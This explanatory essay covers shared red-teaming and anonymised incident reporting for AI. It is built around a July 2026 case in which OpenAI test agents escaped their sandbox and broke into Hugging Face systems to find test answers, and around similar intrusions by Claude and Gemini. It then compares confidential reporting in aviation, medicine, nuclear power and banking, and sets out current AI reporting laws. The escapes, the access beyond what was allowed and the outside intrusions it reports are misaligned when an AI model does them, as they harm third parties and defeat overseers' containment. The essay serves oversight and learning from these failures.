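# Shared red-team exercises and anonymised incident reporting: how AI organisations learn from each other's failures

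## What shared red-teaming and anonymised incident reporting are

Shared red-teaming and anonymised incident reporting are two ways for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) to learn from each other's failures. In a red-team exercise, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules, so that somebody can fix the weakness before it does damage. A shared exercise pools the testers, the targets or the results of several organisations. In anonymised incident reporting, organisations send accounts of things that have already gone wrong to a common body, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. Aviation and nuclear power have long had arrangements of this kind, while AI developers are still building theirs. A break-in in July 2026 illustrates their purpose.

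### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, pursuing a task over many steps with little supervision. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no open route to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how agents got around the isolation, starting on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to their test.

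Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public report of the incident. The company had detected and stopped an intrusion earlier that week, and had reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, but it did not know which model the agents used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about strange activity in a test run, and staff began stopping the test, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an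 OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI blocked the test altogether that day and published its first account on 21 July. In it, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems and begun its forensic work before the two teams connected. For at least four days, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, but neither company knew that the attack came from OpenAI.

OpenAI had had warnings. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around then an internal team noticed. On 27 June on-call staff traced a security alert to an evaluation run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July the company took a compromised internal server offline and tightened its controls. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. In *The Hugging Face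 incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the leaders of the 5 July response did not see the significance of what another team had observed in May. The lesson had not spread even within one company, where sharing it should have been easier than between competitors.

The disclosure of 21 July prompted a search at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing old test records on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, spread over six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed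 to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light in August.

All four cases arose in tests that the same contractor, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a dated list of such accidents, records that Anthropic's rivals Meta and OpenAI both disclosed cases from Irregular's tests in early August. Google's case became public on 18 September, when The Straits Times reported in *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that the Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The developers seem to have learned of the problem through the contractor, since Irregular says it notified all the relevant ones in late July. One fault in its set-up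 had affected four competing developers. If somebody had noticed the January case that month and shared it, the April and May cases might not have happened. But a reporting scheme can only share incidents that somebody has noticed, and nobody had noticed this one.

### Incidents, near misses and exercises

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. Laws and reporting schemes each define incidents differently, so this broad definition doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the July events.

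A narrower term, "control incident", comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a set of voluntary practices from three US agencies: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed, and in doing so compromises the limits or oversight that its operator imposed. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, that counts as instruction and falls outside the term. The event need not harm others. By this definition, the agents that reached the internet from OpenAI's sandbox on 26 May caused a control incident some six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

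The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The July break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, so it could easily have ended up in two reporting schemes as two unrelated events.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The failed attempt of 8 May is a good example because the agent tried to get out, but the controls held and nobody outside was harmed. In hindsight, it was also the least harmful warning available.

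Anthropic's cases fit these categories less well. The company had instructed Claude to break into a target and wrongly told it that it had no internet access, so in most of the runs Claude attacked real systems, believing they were part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. The agencies' definition probably still covers it, because the definition includes implicit limits on the task, and the agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as one possible example. However, two companies using the same definition could classify the same event differently.

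The US document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) throughout, where most other writers say "advanced AI", and its full term for an incident is "SI control incident". As recently as May 2026, *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), still referred to AI incidents. Despite the new wording, the practices apply to organisations that already train, test or deploy highly capable agents.

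The test that went wrong in July resembled a red-team exercise. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at attack, so it gave them practice software as a target. Nobody had asked them to test the sandbox. In a red-team exercise aimed at the sandbox, people or agents would have tried to escape from it while somebody watched. NIST, NSA and CISA now recommend this kind of exercise. They say developers should red-team their controls with both humans and AI systems before relying on them, and should use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes AI red-teaming as a "time-bound evaluation of risks". The time limit matters because the system keeps running after the exercise ends. Testers often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that made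 the system do something it should have refused or avoided.

### Anonymous, confidential and de-identified reports

People use "anonymous" loosely for three different arrangements. In a strictly anonymous report, nobody knows who the author is, including the body that receives it. This protects the sender, but the receiver cannot ask follow-up questions and has little chance of checking the account. In a confidential report, the receiving body knows who the author is but tells nobody else. In a de-identified report, the receiver or the author has edited the text after it was written to remove or blur details that would identify the person or organisation concerned.

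In anonymised incident reporting, an organisation usually reports in confidence to a trusted intermediary, which publishes the lesson with identifying details removed. The intermediary neither punishes nor competes with the organisations that report to it.

OpenAI's technical report de-identifies one company, whose service the agents used for storage, by calling it only "Organization 1". Readers can follow the events without the name. Removing Hugging Face's name would have done little to conceal its identity, because it had announced its own break-in five days before OpenAI came forward. Any account of an AI agent attacking a large host of models and datasets that July would have identified it.

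### Sharing, reporting and response

The word "reporting" is ambiguous in a second way. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, tried to clear this up. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities by timing, direction and purpose. The last row of the table applies the distinction to the July case.

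| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a fixed period | At once, while the incident unfolds |
| Direction | Between all participants | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| July 2026 | Anthropic urges other developers to check their test records | Hugging Face informs law enforcement (the nearest equivalent) | Hugging Face replaces credentials and rebuilds machines |

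Under this scheme, most anonymised incident reporting counts as information sharing, despite its name, because it is voluntary and everyone who takes part receives the lessons. The Forum also treats near misses as information sharing. It argues that they will often fall below the threshold for a formal report, and that too broad a legal duty could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. Its members have an interest in keeping that duty narrow, since it would bind them. The worry is still reasonable, because if a remark in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to notify a regulator, company lawyers will advise against making it.

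### What each method misses

Red-team exercises can find a weakness before anyone gets hurt, and they can measure how often it appears. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure for its Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test it could not solve any other way. Another developer could repeat such a test on its own model and compare the rates.

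Red-team exercises are limited by the imagination of whoever designs them. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July break-in, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. AI executives told Mills that agents often get past guardrails using techniques that may never have occurred to a human. Incident reports fill some of this gap because they record what systems did in training, testing and ordinary use, whether or not a tester had thought of it. Mills's unnamed sources described tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing. These came from both internal tests and the real world, and most had caused no known harm.

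Incident reports cover only events that someone has noticed, and Anthropic's January case sat in the records for months before anyone did. Reports alone also don't show how often incidents occur. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a count of tens of thousands of episodes can't show whether a system is getting safer unless readers also know how many runs the episodes came from and how hard those runs pushed the model.

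Each method can make up for the other's weaknesses. An incident report can show what to test for, and a test can measure how often the failure occurs, which a report cannot. After the break-in, OpenAI used what it had learned from a report to build a new test, which measures how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it during the same evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT.

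### Who bears the cost

The difficulty with these practices is that the organisation that reports a failure bears the burden, while everyone else gets the benefit.

OpenAI's disclosure helped others. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, Anthropic looked for cases of its own and found some, and the maker of the software through which the agents had escaped could work on patches for its other customers. Competitors wanted more information. Within three days, Fortune had published *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) and OpenAI was promising a technical report for everyone, which it delivered five weeks after the disclosure. OpenAI itself got mostly trouble in return. The Record, in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, expected questions about liability and could not say whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

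OpenAI had little choice by then, since the victim had already gone public. Google, by contrast, knew in July about Gemini's three intrusions and, as Willison notes, disclosed them only when a newspaper asked in September. Google explained this by saying that the model had done the companies no harm and had stopped once it determined that they were real. It did make sure that the three companies knew, but other developers could have used the account in July, and the public record shows no consequences for Google from the delay beyond some bad press.

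The temptation to keep quiet is even stronger after a near miss, because there is no victim to report it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or giving rivals an advantage, and economists have modelled the incentive to keep quiet. Confidentiality and de-identification reduce the risk to whoever sends a report. Safe harbours and evidentiary privileges can also reduce it. A safe harbour is a legal promise that an act, such as reporting one's own failure, will not bring a stated penalty. An evidentiary privilege keeps certain documents out of court.

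## What confidential reporting achieved in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and banking

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a third party and, within limits, avoid a penalty. Hospitals, nuclear operators and banks later built schemes on different terms. Some of these changed how people work, while others mostly collected reports. The number of reports a scheme receives is a poor guide to whether it changed how people work.

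### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, diverted to Dulles airport in Virginia because of strong winds. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 nautical miles out. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude his chart gave for a later part of the approach. He noticed that the chart also showed a minimum of 3,400 feet further out, but decided it did not apply to his route. The aircraft hit a ridge about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in a report now online as NTSB (2022).

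Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach. They cleared the high ground, landed safely and discovered the error only when they reviewed the chart afterwards. *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, identifies the airline as United. That January, United had started an internal programme that let pilots report anonymously and without fear of punishment by the company, and the crew used it.

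After receiving the report, the airline contacted the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and would normally watch the flight on radar. It also showed the chart to several of its other pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It sent a reminder to its own crews, but TWA's crews received none.

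The NTSB investigators praised the internal programme and regretted that its lesson had not been shared more widely. They also found a failure that better sharing between airlines would not have prevented. The US Air Force and TWA had told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the words "cleared for the approach". The agency had known of the confusion for several years, and the investigators listed its failure to act as a contributing factor in the crash.

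### Why the regulator could not collect the reports

Witnesses told the investigators that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA responded in spring 1975 by starting its own reporting programme and promising to waive disciplinary action in many cases. Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's system, told AOPA that the FAA programme received no reports in six months.

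In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a history of the scheme, Connell's predecessor Reynard attributes the silence to misgivings about giving sensitive information to an agency that could discipline the people who supplied it. The pilots' union told the FAA that it could have a reporting system but could not receive the reports itself. The FAA turned to NASA, which had no power to punish anybody and already employed researchers who studied human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Billings, a NASA researcher, recorded at the time that it received 1,464 reports in its first quarter.

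The change of recipient may not explain the whole difference. Connell recalls that the FAA's deputy administrator also fought for very strong immunity incentives, so pilots got a more trustworthy recipient and stronger protection at about the same time. In 1979 the FAA narrowed the waiver while NASA went on receiving the reports, and the system kept growing, to about 38,000 reports a year by the early 2000s and 94,302 in 2017. Air traffic also grew over those decades, but the system evidently did not depend only on a generous waiver. Reynard thought that a scheme could conceivably start without any waiver of penalties, but not without a promise to keep reports out of enforcement cases.

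### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, on paper or online. The form contains a narrative and an identification strip with the reporter's contact details. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt. It normally keeps no copy of the strip, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules. A report is therefore confidential at first and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the strip.

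Before returning the strip, staff check for reports of crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, all with the names attached. When Reynard ran the system, a lawyer with a background in aviation made this check, and staff told the people concerned where their reports had gone.

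At least two analysts then read each report. An analyst can telephone the reporter to clarify something, which is known as a callback, but must do so before the strip is returned. Because the strip is returned quickly, the time for callbacks is limited. Analysts do not investigate and may not contact anybody else to check the story, so a report remains one participant's account.

The analysts replace the names of people, companies and aircraft with generic terms, and every airport becomes "ZZZ". If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else could fix it. The rest go into a database, and the public can search only part of it. According to AOPA, that part contains about 7% of all reports received, chosen by the reviewers.

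The protection for reporters has two parts. Under the first, use immunity, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except where a crime or accident is involved. A federal regulation has guaranteed this since 1979. The second is the waiver, or transactional immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

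- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

Because of the deadline, pilots often have to report a mistake before they know whether anyone noticed it. The FAA can still open a case if it learns of the event from another source, and the pilot then produces the stamped strip. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

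Avoiding a penalty is clearly one reason to file, but about 42% of reports involve no broken rule, according to AOPA. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. That record, over fifty years and more than two million reports, probably reassures pilots more than the legal text does.

### What aviation gained

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the agency usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 245 reports.

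The clearest successes are local fixes. Pilots reported that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. NASA issued an alert, which also reached the state's energy commission, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned. In its first quarter, the reporting system sent 130 alerts and received replies to 108, and Billings recorded action under way on 70 of them.

NASA also claims some credit for larger changes, including a 1981 rule that bars airline crews from non-essential conversation at critical stages of flight. Controllers now give an altitude when they say "cleared for the approach", and AOPA says the reports helped show the need for this, but the investigators of Flight 514 had already reached the same conclusion from the crash. NASA concedes that the number of accidents its system has prevented is "unknowable".

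The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a voluntary group of US government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions. It formed in 1997, after US airlines had suffered 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months, in which 841 people died. Its goal was to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years.

An FAA analyst who took part describes the method in AeroSafety World (2007). Teams traced the chain of events in well-documented accidents of one type, such as flying into the ground under control. They listed changes that might have prevented the accidents, 106 for that first type, and scored each for its likely effect. Other teams then rejected those that were too expensive, too slow or impractical, and drew up plans for who would do what by when. Members kept sensitive data confidential unless its owner agreed to release it, and were expected to support any measure the group agreed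 on.

By late 2007 the group estimated that risk had fallen by 73%. Analysts modelled this figure by weighting past accidents by severity and estimating how much of that risk each completed project would remove. The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) later reported a fall of 83% between 1998 and 2008. It attributes the fall to the team alone in one passage, but also to new aircraft, regulations and "other activities" in another.

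Nobody can say how much of this fall is due to confidential reporting. The team began with accident investigations, which take place whether or not anybody volunteers information, and turned to incident data only later. Equipment also improved over the same decades. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), from the pilots' union ALPA, recounts that after the TWA crash the government required airliners to carry devices that warn of approaching ground. ASRS opened at around the same time, so a fall in that type of accident could be due to either the devices or the reporting. There is no comparison group, since every US airline flew in the same airspace under the same rules.

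Flying was getting safer anyway. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has halved roughly every ten years for five decades. If US risk would have halved between 1998 and 2008 without the team, the 83% fall still left it at about a third of the level expected from that trend. This comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it suggests that something in those years worked unusually well. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (FAA, 2018) credits a 95% drop in deaths per passenger over twenty years to a set of programmes, of which voluntary reporting is one.

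### The reports before the 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls there for years. Homendy (2026), presenting the investigators' analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, said that pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport through their airlines' own reporting programmes between February 2020 and October 2024. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programmes at 262 operators, which run alongside NASA's system.

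Radar data showed that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airliners an average of about 67 times a year, compared with some 18 pilot reports a year. An automated FAA system flagged 874 events in the area over three years, but reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the events as a near collision.

After a near collision in 2013 at almost the same spot, a group of controllers suggested moving or closing the helicopter route. Higher management did neither, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. When the group asked to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners, and one that found out changed its procedures.

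The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, and the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. The same two problems had contributed to the TWA crash half a century earlier. Legal protection had also not removed the pressure to keep quiet. At the board's hearing, one speaker said that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

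### Medicine: millions of reports

Hospitals took aviation as a model. In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year, and discussed NASA's system as an example. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes how the Department of Veterans Affairs signed an agreement with NASA in May 2000 to build a copy for its own hospitals.

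England's National Reporting and Learning System opened in 2003 and by the end of the 2010s was receiving more than two million reports a year, about as many as ASRS has collected in fifty years. Learn from Patient Safety Events fully replaced it in 2024 and also receives millions of reports.

The United States relied on legal protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created Patient Safety Organizations, independent bodies that collect and analyse reports from hospitals and other providers. Material that a hospital prepares for one of these bodies is confidential and privileged, so a patient's lawyer usually cannot obtain it or use it in court. The privilege does not cover the medical record itself. Its limits remain contested, and in 2017 Florida's supreme court held that it did not protect incident records that state law required hospitals to keep. Participation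 is voluntary, and in 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation. Most of those hospitals believed its feedback had helped to prevent further harm. But the national database meant to combine the reports did not open until that year, fourteen years after the Act.

Audits show how much these systems miss. Auditors have clinicians look for harm in a sample of patient records, then check whether the hospital had a report of it. In a 2007 *BMJ* study of one English hospital, Sari and colleagues found 110 incidents that had harmed patients, of which the reporting system had picked up six. In 2012 the US inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had often not thought of the event as something to report, so fear of punishment doesn't fully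 explain the gap. An audit published by the same office in 2025 put the captured share at about half and found that few of the captured events led to any improvement.

Critics therefore argue that medicine copied the wrong part of aviation's approach to reporting. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both fields, argues that health services focused on collecting reports and did too little to investigate them. A nurse who reports the same faulty pump three times and hears nothing has little reason to report it again.

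Defenders of the English system reply that it was never meant to count harm, and that a hospital with many reports may simply have more candid staff. Clinicians review the most serious reports nationally and issue safety alerts, and pooling reports from all hospitals can reveal a rare hazard that any single hospital might see once in ten years. But the health service has conceded part of the criticism, and since 2022 it has told hospitals to investigate fewer incidents in more depth.

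### Nuclear power: inspectors and insurers

The nuclear industry had a warning similar to the TWA one. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. The operators' instruments misled them into thinking the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and somebody worked out what was wrong after about twenty minutes. The plant suffered no serious damage.

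An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, saw what could have happened at full power. In February 1978 he wrote a memo urging the company to tell its other customers not to shut off the pumps in this situation. The memo stalled in internal discussion, and the company never sent the instruction. On 28 March 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where another Babcock & Wilcox reactor was running at nearly full power. The operators made the same mistake and took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half of the core melted.

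Within months the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every US nuclear operator joined. Plants report events to INPO, and its staff circulate the significant ones to all members, with recommendations in serious cases. Babcock & Wilcox had missed the step of circulating the warning. Roughly every two years, INPO also sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to spend weeks at each site, partly to check what the plant did about earlier recommendations.

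The institute grades each plant and shares the grades with the chief executives of the other companies, but not with the public. A poor grade is embarrassing and can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting them. Operators put up with this partly because another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The regulator can also shut plants down, and the institute has used that threat to press companies that ignored it.

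US reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90% since the early 2000s, which suggests far fewer breakdowns. Stricter regulation and the sale of plants to more experienced companies also contributed, so the institute's effect is as hard to isolate as the effect of reporting in aviation. The institute's checks have also failed, as they did at Davis-Besse, the plant where the ignored warning of 1977 originated. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, although the industry had been circulating warnings about that kind of corrosion for years.

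### Banking: losses without names

Banks share a narrower kind of information. Twelve banks founded the Operational Riskdata eXchange (ORX), a non-profit association, in 2002, and it now has around a hundred members, mostly banks and insurers. Members pool data on operational losses, meaning money lost through fraud, failed systems, human error or legal trouble rather than through bad loans or market movements.

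Each participating bank sends ORX every loss of €20,000 or more in a standard format, with the amount, the dates, the line of business and the type of event. ORX checks the data, removes the bank's identity and returns the pooled results only to banks that contributed, so no bank can learn from the others' losses without reporting its own. Without the fixed threshold, each bank would decide which losses to report, and nobody could compare the figures.

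Rival banks agreed to pool their loss data because each had too little of its own. A single bank may never have suffered a large fraud, but it still has to estimate how likely one is and how much it would cost. International capital rules gave banks another reason, because a bank that wanted to calculate its own capital requirement for such losses had to take outside data into account. Regulators later agreed to replace these internal calculations with a standard formula, but banks still use the pool to compare themselves with their peers and to estimate how bad a given scenario could get.

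The pool works well for estimating how often losses occur and how large they are, but it is much less useful for learning how they happened. A bank that learns that its peers lose a lot to payment errors still has to find its own payment errors. Very large losses are also hard to anonymise. A code number could not have hidden Société Générale's identity when it lost €4.9 billion through a rogue trader in 2008.

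### What the effective schemes had in common

People rarely report their own mistakes to somebody who can punish them, as the FAA found in 1975. But removing the fear of punishment is not enough. American hospitals have had a federal legal privilege for incident reports for two decades and still miss much of the harm they cause, largely because staff don't recognise it as reportable. In banking, ORX avoids this problem by setting its reporting threshold in euros, which leaves little to interpretation.

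The effective schemes also have experts examine each report. ASRS can have two specialists read every report and phone its author because it receives only about 10,000 a month. An English system that receives nearly twenty times as many could not do that, and its reviewers concentrate on the worst cases. Feedback keeps people reporting. Reynard believed that most people would stop filing reports if they saw no results, so NASA sent every reporter a current safety bulletin with the returned strip. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* credits much of the system's success to an advisory committee from across the industry, which helped design it from the start.

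The systems differ most in who has to act on reports. ASRS does not demand fixes or check for them, and Connell defends this on the grounds that people would be less willing to report if ASRS appeared to take sides. ASRS therefore depends on the FAA to follow up, and the FAA did not follow up on the information it had before the Washington collision. INPO, by contrast, inspects and grades the companies that report to it. This would probably deter individual pilots from reporting, but it works for companies that cannot easily leave and that all suffer if one of them has an accident.

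Most AI incident reports would come from companies, so in this respect AI developers resemble nuclear operators and banks more than pilots. The NASA waiver protects one person's licence, and whether the law could protect a company in a similar way is a separate question. A shared scheme would not have fixed OpenAI's internal failure to pass on its warning of May 2026, just as an industry-wide system could not have made the FAA listen to TWA. AI companies also could not simply copy ORX, because a table of losses shows only how often something goes wrong. A developer who wants to prevent another sandbox escape needs to know how the last one happened, and that part of a report is the most likely to reveal who wrote it.

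## Where AI incidents are reported today

As of December 2026, an organisation can report an AI failure through about ten channels, rather than on a single form like NASA's. Most of the channels are less than two years old, and they differ in who may use them, what they accept and whether the report keeps the sender's name. The law requires reporting through some of them by a deadline, so a developer should check those first.

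### Legal duties and deadlines

According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that one of its agents has broken out. At least three states have passed their own laws.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the handful of large developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public may also file reports, so a hospital that runs somebody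 else's model can report an incident but is not required to.

SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The law covers so few companies and kinds of event that the office may struggle to make the summary both informative and anonymous.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta point out that both laws use essentially the same definition of an incident as California, so developers will still have to report only a small set of events.

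The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Act does not put that in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which most of the large developers have signed, does:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
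- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its end.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how these deadlines work. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. If all these rules had been in force and had covered the event, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under the 72-hour laws, 25 July under the European code and 4 August in California. All of these deadlines run from when the developer finds out, so none would have shortened the time OpenAI took to make the connection.

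### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records. The wording of SB 53 makes their conclusion easy to follow. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
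- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test meant to bring out that behaviour.

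Nobody was hurt in July and the damage came nowhere near a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but exploiting flaws in a sandbox is not obviously the same as deceiving the company that built it. Somebody would also have to show that the event raised the risk of a catastrophe. The exception for tests probably matters less, since OpenAI was measuring its models' skill at hacking, not their willingness to deceive. A near miss is even further from meeting the bar than a breakout, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

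The European definition is wider, but it may still not cover the break-in. A serious incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in caused any of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

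OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may therefore be facing an inquiry over an event it had no duty to report, which could discourage other companies from reporting voluntarily. But the AI Office had reason to object, because regulators learn little from thin reports. Other developers might have learned nothing even from a full report, since, as GovAI notes, the European rules do not require developers to share their lessons across the industry.

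### Reporting to the US government

Two federal channels for reporting AI incidents emerged within eight days in October 2026. The White House channel came with an order, while the technical agencies' channel is voluntary.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The next day it informed the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI. The task force's leaders replied with a statement instructing all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, which they called "not optional". The statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cited no statute and named no penalty. The nearest thing to a legal basis is an accord that AI executives signed with President Trump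 in September, which he has called "morally binding".

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days to settle how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), which gives it until mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build the reporting system. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Until Michael's system exists, a company can only contact the task force directly, as Anthropic did.

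A company that does so should not expect confidentiality. The task force told Anthropic that it wanted "full transparency to the entities involved and the public". One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies. In 1975, American pilots could report incidents to an agency with similar powers, but they submitted no reports. AI companies may be more willing to report when an outside victim is likely to find out anyway, as the State Department might have.

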